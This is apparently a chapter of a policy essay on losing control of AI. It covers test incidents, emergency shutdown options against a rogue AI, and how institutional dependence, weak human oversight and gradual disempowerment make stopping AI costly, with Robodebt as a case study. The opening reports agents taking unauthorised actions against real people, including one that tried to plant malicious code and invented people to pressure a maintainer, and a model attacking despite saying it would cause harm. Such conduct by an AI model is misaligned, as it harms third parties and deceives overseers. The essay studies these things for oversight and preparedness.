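Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August. A much larger search of its records turned up no others as serious. Google had three cases in which, it said, the model ended the intrusion itself when it found that it had entered a real company's systems. Google had known about them since July and disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Willison (2026). Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026) in August and said it was investigating.

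The UK AI Security Institute caught its agents faster, but they had already been misbehaving since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system, and the team running the test began investigating within minutes. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

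The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so nothing had escaped. It had not told them what they were forbidden to do there, because it thought models trained to behave well did not need telling. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the episode in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. An overseer who relies on asking a system what it thinks of a plan, as the human in the off-switch game might, could get a correct answer and still mispredict what the system will do.

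All these incidents took place in tests, and the numbers are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public product. The incidents are better evidence about the institutions. Some of the world's best-equipped AI developers and testers were running their own experiments on systems they had full authority to stop, and in most cases they did not know for days, weeks or months that there was anything to stop. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and the summer's incidents support that view. A water company or a benefits agency would probably do worse, unless its supplier monitored the system for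 it.

### Planning for the emergency

In each of these incidents, somebody could find the machines running the model and switch them off. Two 2025 studies by RAND, an American research organisation, consider what governments could do in an emergency, including one where this is no longer possible.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Elika Somani and colleagues, describes the response as detecting the incident, escalating it to people who can act, and then containing the system and limiting the damage. It recommends that governments and developers settle the main questions beforehand, such as which warning signs count, who must tell whom, and who does what when a warning comes.

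OpenAI's failure between May and July shows why escalation deserves its own plan. One team had seen the warning signs, but the people in charge of the response in July did not know what those signs meant. Such preparation is less of a burden than the alternatives, though it requires skilled staff who may wait years for an emergency, exercises that interrupt other work, and tolerance for false alarms. It also depends on what developers are willing to report. Google said nothing over the summer, so any government plan that began with a call from the company would have failed. Containment works only while the system is still somewhere that people can isolate.

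Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* assumes that containment has failed, that a hostile AI has spread to computers around the world, and that governments want to remove it from all of them. Vermeer examines three options.

The most violent option for stopping an AI is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere, which can damage electronics and power grids across a very wide area. It would also damage hospitals, water systems and the food supply, and many people would die. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for the start of a war. The pulse might not even work, because the damage would be uneven, shielded equipment could survive, and covering the United States alone would take dozens of explosions. An AI with copies on several continents would survive anything short of a worldwide bombardment.

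Another option is to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic and look up its addresses, or by physically cutting connections. This would keep copies of the AI from communicating and spreading further, but it would also halt payments, deliveries and much of the communication governments would need to coordinate the response. The internet has no central switch because it consists of tens of thousands of separate networks in different countries. Their operators would have to act more or less together, some against their own governments' wishes. Each copy of the AI could also keep running on the machine it already occupied, so people would still have to find and clear those machines before reconnecting them.

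The last option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Governments could release a simple program that spreads between computers and uses up the resources the AI needs, or a more capable one that finds and disables it. This would do less physical damage than a pulse, and it might reach machines that officials could not locate. But somebody would have to build and test the program before the emergency, and it would have to outperform an AI that had already beaten everyone's defences. It would also enter millions of computers without their owners' consent, including the ones that run hospitals. A program capable enough to work would itself be an autonomous system spread across the world, and its makers might be unable to recall it.

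Vermeer concludes that none of the three options can be relied on, and that all would need preparation and international cooperation that do not yet exist. No AI system has spread in this way, so the scenario is speculative and the estimates of what each option would achieve are rough. A government would also have to be nearly certain of the danger before it blacked out a continent or disconnected its own economy, and the AI would be spreading while officials gathered the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute needed far less certainty to end its test runs on 28 July, because almost nobody outside the institute depended on them.

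## How dependence makes stopping too costly

A government can have the legal power to stop an AI system, a working off switch and good evidence of danger, and still leave the system running because too much else would stop with it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described how societies get into this position in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change or abandon it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), by Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". In 1908, for example, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Everyone now knows about the pollution, but in whole suburbs people cannot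 live without a car.

Stopping an AI system is hard partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that groups with an interest in a technology form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. If a benefits agency has handed its claims to AI agents, those groups include the supplier and the finance ministry, which has already spent the savings. They also include claimants who now get their money in two days instead of six weeks and would reasonably object to a shutdown.

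Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". He found high control costs in technologies such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, which took years to build and needed a great deal of capital and specialised infrastructure. An agency can subscribe to AI agents in an afternoon and cancel the next month, but their control cost comes mainly from what the agency gets rid of, above all the people who used to do the work, rather than from what it builds.

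### A rule for when to stop

A simple rule makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the figures do not describe any real system. An institution should stop a system when the probability of harm times the size of the harm exceeds the cost of stopping:

*p* × *H* > *D* × (1 − *F*) × *V*

On the left, *p* is the probability of harm and *H* is its size. On the right, *D* is the share of services that depend on the system, *F* is the share of the lost work that fallback capacity could cover, and *V* is the value of the services over the period the system is off.

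Suppose an AI system supports services worth 10 billion in total and could cause 50 billion in harm. If 5% of the services depend on the system and there is no fallback, stopping it costs 0.05 × 1 × 10 = 0.5 billion, so officials should stop it once the probability of harm exceeds 0.5 / 50 = 1%. If 60% of the services depend on it and fallbacks can cover 10% of those, stopping it costs 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 billion, and the threshold rises to 10.8%. Officials who follow this rule would then tolerate almost eleven times the risk, even though the system is no safer.

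As dependence on an AI system grows, officials need much better evidence to justify stopping it. Suppose experts' estimates of the probability that the system will cause harm range from 2% to 20%. At 5% dependence, even the lowest estimate is above the threshold for stopping it, so the disagreement doesn't matter. At 60% dependence, the threshold falls within that range, so officials have to work out which experts are right, and the most convincing evidence may come only after the harm has happened.

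The rule doesn't distinguish between losses that a country can recover from and losses that it can't. Because a system stopped by mistake can be restarted, while deaths caused by leaving it running are permanent, officials have reason to stop it earlier than the rule implies, at least for long enough to investigate. The exception is when the shutdown would itself do permanent harm, as it might in a hospital. The threshold is also calculated as if a stop order always prevents the harm. If the order has only an even chance of doing so, the threshold in the second case doubles to 21.6%.

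The harms and benefits of a shutdown also don't all fall on one person. A minister who orders a shutdown will get the blame for every payment that fails that week, and can't prove that it prevented any harm. Ministers will therefore probably wait longer than they would if they followed the rule.

### How dependence builds up

A country can come to depend on one system for 60% of its services without anyone deciding that it should, through a series of decisions that each look sensible. The series usually begins with competition. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that competition narrows choice, because firms that all expect the same future race to get there and stop exploring alternatives. A benefits agency has no rivals, but the finance ministry compares the agency's cost per claim with other agencies' costs.

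Human approval is an obvious thing to cut. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is optimistic about keeping AI under control. But it predicts that where a person must approve every action, that person will usually approve them without checking, or the business will lose out to a less safe one. The essay also argues that competition can reward safety. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is visible at once, whereas an agency's customers can't see that it can no longer work without AI until the AI is off.

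The agency saves money mostly by employing fewer people, which it can do without dismissing anybody. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the AI developer's hiring as its use of agents grew. Anthropic is not a typical employer, and the number of junior hires may not have fallen. Still, experienced staff start out as junior staff, so an employer that stops hiring juniors will have less fallback capacity years later.

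The work can also grow beyond what human staff could handle. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners build power stations because they expect demand to rise, and demand then rises because consumers adjust to the plentiful supply. Similarly, because the benefits agency's agents can check every claimant's income each month for almost nothing, parliament might make monthly checks a legal duty. Rehiring all the old caseworkers would then no longer be enough, because they checked only once a year.

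People who keep their jobs may lose some of their skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find polyps, growths in the bowel. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. After the introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

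The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months might explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but exposure to AI still predicted fewer detections after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Fortune (2025) that the results were a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause.

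The AI can still be worth buying. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI assistance raised detection by about 8 percentage points. But patients may be worse off when their doctor has to work without it, as would happen after a shutdown. A hospital that measured its fallback capacity by counting doctors would not notice if their unaided skills had declined.

### Shared suppliers and AI that maintains AI

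Fallback capacity is also easy to count more than once. Ten agencies might each plan to hire temporary staff from the same firm if their AI failed, which works as long as only one of them needs to. If all ten use the same AI supplier and it fails, they will all need the staff at the same time.

The CrowdStrike outage is a recent example of a shared component failing. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to its software for protecting Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Systems went down at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, and many English doctors' surgeries went back to paper. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The fix was simple, but on many machines a technician had to apply it by hand.

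The outage gives some idea of what stopping a widely used system might do, although it involved no rogue AI and no deliberate shutdown. The 8.5 million machines were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, so a small share of machines can support a large share of services. Services were also slow to return, even though the update was withdrawn quickly. A government that switched off a popular model for an hour could face a recovery lasting days.

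Dependence on a supplier also gives the supplier power. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Kelly that reliance on foreign technology gives other countries and companies an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells a domestic alternative, but customers share his worry. In a survey by the technology company Proton, which Kelly also cites, 74% of respondents feared losing access to services.

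Dependence becomes harder to undo when AI systems build, repair and monitor other AI systems, because switching one off may take away the means of fixing the rest. AI developers are furthest along in using AI this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI increasingly helps to build its own next version, and the company estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Instead, employees build tools to keep track of the agents.

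Outsiders can't easily tell how dependent such a company has become. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That commercial reason is understandable, but a regulator would need the same kind of evidence to estimate how disruptive stopping Claude would be.

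### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of dependence will grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Diffusion takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around it.

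Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test, and one hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in trials but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that institutions can control AI with fairly ordinary engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that halt it at a set limit. They expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

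In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), makes the same point with the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day.

Adoption has grown since then, but much of it is still shallow. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday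 life", and Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds its adoption so normal that it is boring.

The best test of the mechanism comes from software companies, where adoption has gone furthest. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised programmers' productivity more than they raised the firms' output. With AI agents, human review held output back. Reviews took longer, and reviewers commented more and sent back a larger share of the changes. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and it means that people still have some control over the work.

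It also gives each of those firms a reason to review less. Narayanan and Kapoor call the removal of such bottlenecks an "ever-present temptation", but they expect the resulting errors to keep firms from giving in to it. Errors that show up within weeks may deter firms, but a loss of fallback capacity is less likely to, because it does no harm until somebody needs the fallback.

The national figures also average over very different institutions. Low adoption across the economy gives a parliament time to write laws, but it doesn't help a particular agency that has already handed over its claims. Nor does a count of users measure dependence. For 2024, 11 US federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI to the Government Accountability Office, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and some of those uses would hardly be missed. The Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude is better evidence of how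 hard a system can be to give up. (Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.)

Slow adoption can still lead to complete dependence. Electricity spread slowly, and no country could now switch it off. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly objects that a transformation can be gradual and still differ in kind from anything before it. The guide mentions that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that institutions are slow to adopt new technology, but it equally suggests that they are slow to give up what they already use. If an agency takes ten years to adopt AI, removing it may take another ten.

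Narayanan and Kapoor have since said more precisely where their view might fail. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that makes AI better. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. In a note that September about Anthropic's figures, he argued that the human bottleneck "is essential for remaining in control", and that this control could fail if AI research is fully automated. He would regulate that closed loop directly, which he thinks is a better target than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

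In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated that human and organisational change will set the pace. They reported that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced when attempting open-ended research. But they also wrote that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and that resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The 2025 essay had argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The two positions are compatible, but the newer one puts much more weight on work that institutions have yet to do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, an agency adopting AI today has time to preserve its fallback capacity, though it still has to pay for it.

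### What it costs to stay able to stop

A country can close a dangerous power station because others produce the same electricity. Collingridge's advice for keeping options open is similar. He recommends choosing many small, replaceable units over a few large ones and accepting the loss of economies of scale. For the benefits agency, this means giving half the claims to each of two AI suppliers. Both have to handle real claims every day, because an unused backup may not work. The agency pays for two contracts, tests every update twice, and can't rely on any feature that only one supplier offers. The protection is also incomplete. Both suppliers may rent the same data centre, and if one model has to stop everywhere, all its customers will turn to the other supplier at once.

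Trained staff in reserve protect against the failure of both suppliers. In the illustration, raising fallback capacity from 10% to 50% cuts the cost of stopping from 5.4 billion to 3 billion and lowers the threshold from 10.8% to 6%. If the agency expected to need a shutdown once in twenty years, saving 2.4 billion each time would justify spending up to 120 million a year on the reserve. A finance ministry would see that expense in every budget but might never see the saving, which comes only if there is a shutdown.

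Reserve staff also have to be good at the work, and regular practice may not be enough. In the study of Polish doctors, nearly half of the examinations in the later period were done without AI, yet the detection rate without AI still fell. If over-reliance caused the drop, alternating between working with and without AI did not prevent it. An agency would do well to test its reserve staff on cases with known answers and retrain those whose results slip. It should also give reserve staff enough ordinary claims to keep up with rule changes, even though the agents would process those claims more cheaply.

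By rehearsing shutdowns, the agency can measure how well it copes without its agents instead of guessing. It could switch them off for an hour on a quiet day, then for an afternoon, then for a week, and count how many payments go out late. Each rehearsal is likely to reveal a problem nobody knew about, such as a form that only the agents can open. But some of the people whose payments are late will have no savings, so the agency needs to set aside money for emergency payments before it begins. Rehearsing only on quiet days would avoid most of the harm, but it would overstate how well the agency can manage without the agents.

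Partial shutdown is often the cheapest remedy, if the designers planned for it. The agency might let its agents keep reading applications and drafting letters, but take away their power to suspend payments. Suppose this costs a fifth as much as a full shutdown and prevents four-fifths of the harm. It would then cost 1.08 billion and prevent 40 billion in harm, so it is worth doing once the probability of harm exceeds 2.7%. Officials could act on much weaker evidence than a full shutdown would require, and could still order a full shutdown later. But to disable one function at a time, the agency has to design the system with its functions separated, and a single agent that does everything from start to finish is usually faster. Officials must also know which function is dangerous. If the agents have found a way to suspend payments through some other system, officials will wrongly believe that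 a partial shutdown has stopped them.

An agency's managers have little reason to pay for preparations for leaving an AI system, since they pay now and a later government gets the benefit. Banks were in a similar position with their computer suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have and test an exit strategy for each supplier that supports a critical function. A parliament could put the same duty on public agencies before they hand their work to AI, while they still employ people who know how to do the work.

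## How officials and citizens lose influence over automated government

An agency could keep all its caseworkers and still lose control over who gets benefits if the caseworkers approved whatever the AI proposed. The off switch would work, a minister would still be legally in charge, and the AI agents would be following their instructions. Because nothing would look like an emergency, nobody would have to decide whether to stop the system.

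*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, gave the idea its name. It makes the general case that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system seeks power or conspires with others.

### Why states have needed their citizens

The argument starts from the claim that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People keep them on course partly through deliberate acts such as voting, suing and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has needed people.

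States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a government that ruined its citizens would also ruin its own budget, army and civil service. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. This need is weaker in states that live on oil revenue instead of broad taxation. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee, Yoshua Bengio, Ashton Anderson and others, notes that such states tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

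AI could remove every state's need for its citizens' taxes and labor. A state could tax the profits of AI companies, defend itself with autonomous weapons and staff its offices with AI agents. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a ministry that keeps people in the process is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human commanders may lose to one that acts without them.

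Elections and oversight would continue, but they would have less influence over what the government does. Members of parliament would vote on bills that AI had drafted, using AI forecasts of the bills' effects. Voters could still vote the government out, but the new ministers would inherit the same AI systems and receive the same advice.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the pressures reinforce each other, which makes it hard to use one part of society to repair another, for example by passing laws to protect wages. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws then increase their profits, and a public that gets its news, entertainment and even companionship from AI may see little to object to.

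The historical part of the argument is persuasive but incomplete. Governments look after pensioners rather well because they vote, even though they neither work nor fight. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But pensioners and Norwegians live in states that need plenty of other people, so neither example shows how a state would behave if it needed nobody. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the paper if anything understates its case, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work.

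### Richer and less powerful

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence over events shrinks, though they may live well, even better than before. In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much influence that they may struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy is more productive than any in history.

Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units that an economy produces. If the economy grows tenfold and people direct 180 of the 1,000 units, they have twice as much as before, but their share has dropped from 90% to 18%. If they later direct only 45 of the 1,000, they have half of what they started with. The first stage, relative disempowerment, would be hard to campaign against because most voters would be getting richer throughout. The danger is that they would then have little power left to resist the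 second stage, when the amount they direct falls below its original level.

The paper's proposed measures begin with detection, meaning research to quantify how much influence people are losing. It also proposes ways to limit the influence of AI:

- a progressive tax on revenue that AI generates, with the proceeds going to people
- rules that require human oversight of key decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets
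- social norms against AI that is too autonomous or answers to nobody

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting, and AI "delegates" that argue for a person's interests. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment altogether.

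Mowshowitz supports trying most of these but expects them to fail under pressure. If nearly all income comes directly or indirectly from AI, a tax on AI revenue is hard to define and easy to avoid. A ban on AI owning assets encourages people to hold assets on an AI's behalf. Human oversight achieves little if the overseers know that they understand less than the system and will probably lose their jobs for slowing it down. Governments already rely on human overseers, so this last doubt can be checked against evidence.

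### An official's 54 seconds

Suppose the benefits agency requires an official to approve every decision. Its agents propose 10,000 decisions a day and twenty officials review them, so each official has 500 cases and about 54 seconds for each. Suppose 2% of the proposals are wrong. If the officials catch a third of those 200 errors but, in their hurry, overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct proposals, they fix 67 mistakes and make 98 new ones. With these invented figures, the agency would make fewer mistakes without the review. A manager who saw the figures would sensibly tell the officials to intervene less, and an approval would soon no longer show that an official had considered the case.

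An official who doubts a proposal also needs something to check it against. A caseworker used to have the file, the rulebook and a colleague at the next desk. Now one copy of a model summarises the file, another explains the rules, and a third drafts the letter to the claimant. If the model misreads the rule on seasonal earnings, all three documents will contain the same error, so comparing them will not reveal it. Asking the model for its reasons may not help because, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model displays may differ from the process that produced its answer. Courts have no reliable way to question a model as they would cross-examine a caseworker.

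When the minister asks whether the agents treat claimants fairly, civil servants may write the evaluation using a model from the company that supplied the agents. The parliamentary committee that examines the evaluation may use the same model to prepare its questions.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which a decision by a system that optimises a stated objective seems more legitimate than an official's personal judgement, and people trust it most where the subject is too complicated for them to check. A fraud score of 0.83 looks like a measurement, although somebody chose what to count and how much weight to give it.

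*Gradual Disempowerment* is about whole societies, but later work describes the same process for one person and one adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user "stops second-guessing it", and that the system's own outputs determine how fast this happens. A test before launch may correctly find that no single answer can do much harm, but the potential for harm changes with use, because an official who checks every answer in January may check none by June.

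### Whether overseers catch errors

Laws often require human oversight of automated systems, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). They all assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green found that the evidence suggests otherwise. He argues that the rules can do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool because an official will check its outputs, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

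Green and Yiling Chen had tested part of this in 2019. They asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants released before trial would miss court or be arrested again, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Even those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging the algorithm's accuracy, which is an overseer's job.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, with samples of 605, 904 and 1,345, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants did not defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This bias did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants shortly after the benefits scandal had made discrimination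 national news. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some used a system designed to be fair and others used one that discriminated. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so having a human decide did not by itself prevent discrimination.

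These experiments used short, artificial tasks, and the first did not use officials. An experienced caseworker who can talk to the claimant might do better. But the experimental subjects also had advantages that real overseers lack. Green told the *Financial Times* that human reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (reported in Hindi 2025, *Green*). The Dutch participants showed no special deference to machines. The problem seems to be that people can't easily tell good advice from bad when they know less about the case than the adviser does, and warning them not to trust computers too much won't solve that.

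Green would move the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its overseers can do what the rules require. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it. This process would be slow, and reviewers might not find much in a model that nobody fully understands, but it would probably have stopped Robodebt.

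### Robodebt

The Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme depended on a single arithmetic calculation and used no AI in the modern sense.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the totals employers had paid them over longer periods, usually a year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight. For example, someone might have earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and lived on benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging put their earnings at A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so they appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

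The department had used averaging before, but its staff had generally investigated discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for records. From 2016 the system sent letters automatically, and recipients had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Anyone who could not, or who never received the letter, could be given a debt based on the average, often with a 10% penalty. The number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

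Warnings came early and from several directions:

- In late 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers advised that averaging did not comply with social security law. The proposal nevertheless went to the cabinet with an assurance that no new legislation was necessary.
- In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that the debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal. Rulings at that level were unpublished and bound nobody in other cases, so the scheme carried on. Carney's appointment ended that September and the government did not renew it.
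- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in the same year and recommended improvements, but left the question of legality unresolved.
- In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the averaging was unlawful. The department left the advice in draft.

Meanwhile, recipients organised online, journalists published their stories, and legal aid lawyers looked for a case that would reach a higher court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court little to decide. Deanna Amato's case went further. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General concluded that the averaging was unlawful, and in November the department stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. On 27 November the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent.

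When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who had received debt notices and died by suicide.

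Robodebt would not count as loss of institutional control in the strict sense, though people often cite it as a case of a machine out of control. Ministers could have ended it at any time. When they told officials to stop using the averages, nothing in the software prevented this, and nobody's benefits depended on it. The government was unwilling to stop it, and parts of the government preferred not to know. The courts also served as a check, but about three years late.

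Robodebt shows how automation weakens the usual ways of correcting a government. Each successful appeal cancelled one debt and left the rule in place. The scheme moved checking from trained staff to the people least able to do it, and it removed the officials who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. AI could make such a scheme harder to correct. Carney could explain what was wrong with Robodebt in a sentence, because the rule simply divided a year's income by 26. If a learned model had produced the debts, a lawyer might have shown that many were wrong without finding a rule for the court to declare unlawful.

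### Seven institutional failure modes

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues try to identify exactly where AI would interrupt the work of government. They treat an institution as a loop in which citizens send in votes, complaints and lawsuits, the institution turns these into decisions, and the decisions go back to citizens in a form they can understand and challenge. The draft describes seven ways AI can break this loop and claims that all are already visible to some degree. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

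| Failure mode | What happens | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people use similar models, and the range of ideas in public debate narrows | Experiments find less varied text; the effect on public debate is a projection |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants agree with their users, whose views harden | Flattery by models is well documented; lasting political effects are not |
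| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments and appeals overwhelm an office | The mechanism is clear, but the main example did not need AI |
| Epistemic flood | Producing false or doubtful material costs far less than checking it | Several real cases, all of limited effect |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct why a system decided as it did | Strong for older scoring software, and likely to be worse for agents |
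| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also get its developer's values | The dependence is real; its effect on policy is unmeasured |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI suppliers more | Mostly a forecast |

AI could overwhelm government offices by making appeals easier to write. Writing an appeal used to take an evening, which kept the number of appeals within what an office could read. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff off election work to answer them. The activists did this without advanced AI, so it is plausible that people could do the same with it. Agencies that respond with fees or complicated forms would mainly shut out people with little money or time.

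The draft's evidence for belief reinforcement includes an experiment on 900 people, in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had personal details about its opponent. That finding is about changing people's minds, so it isn't evidence for belief reinforcement, in which views stop changing, although both could be true.

Normative centralisation is the most original of the seven, because it happens when alignment succeeds. A developer writes rules about what its model should refuse and which framings of a question it should treat as reasonable. A government that cannot adapt the model gets those rules with it, though nobody elected the people who wrote them. The Pentagon noticed Anthropic's two restrictions because they were in a contract, but a welfare ministry would be less likely to notice how a model describes poverty. Ministries with enough staff can reduce this influence by adapting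 an open-weight model or comparing several suppliers' answers.

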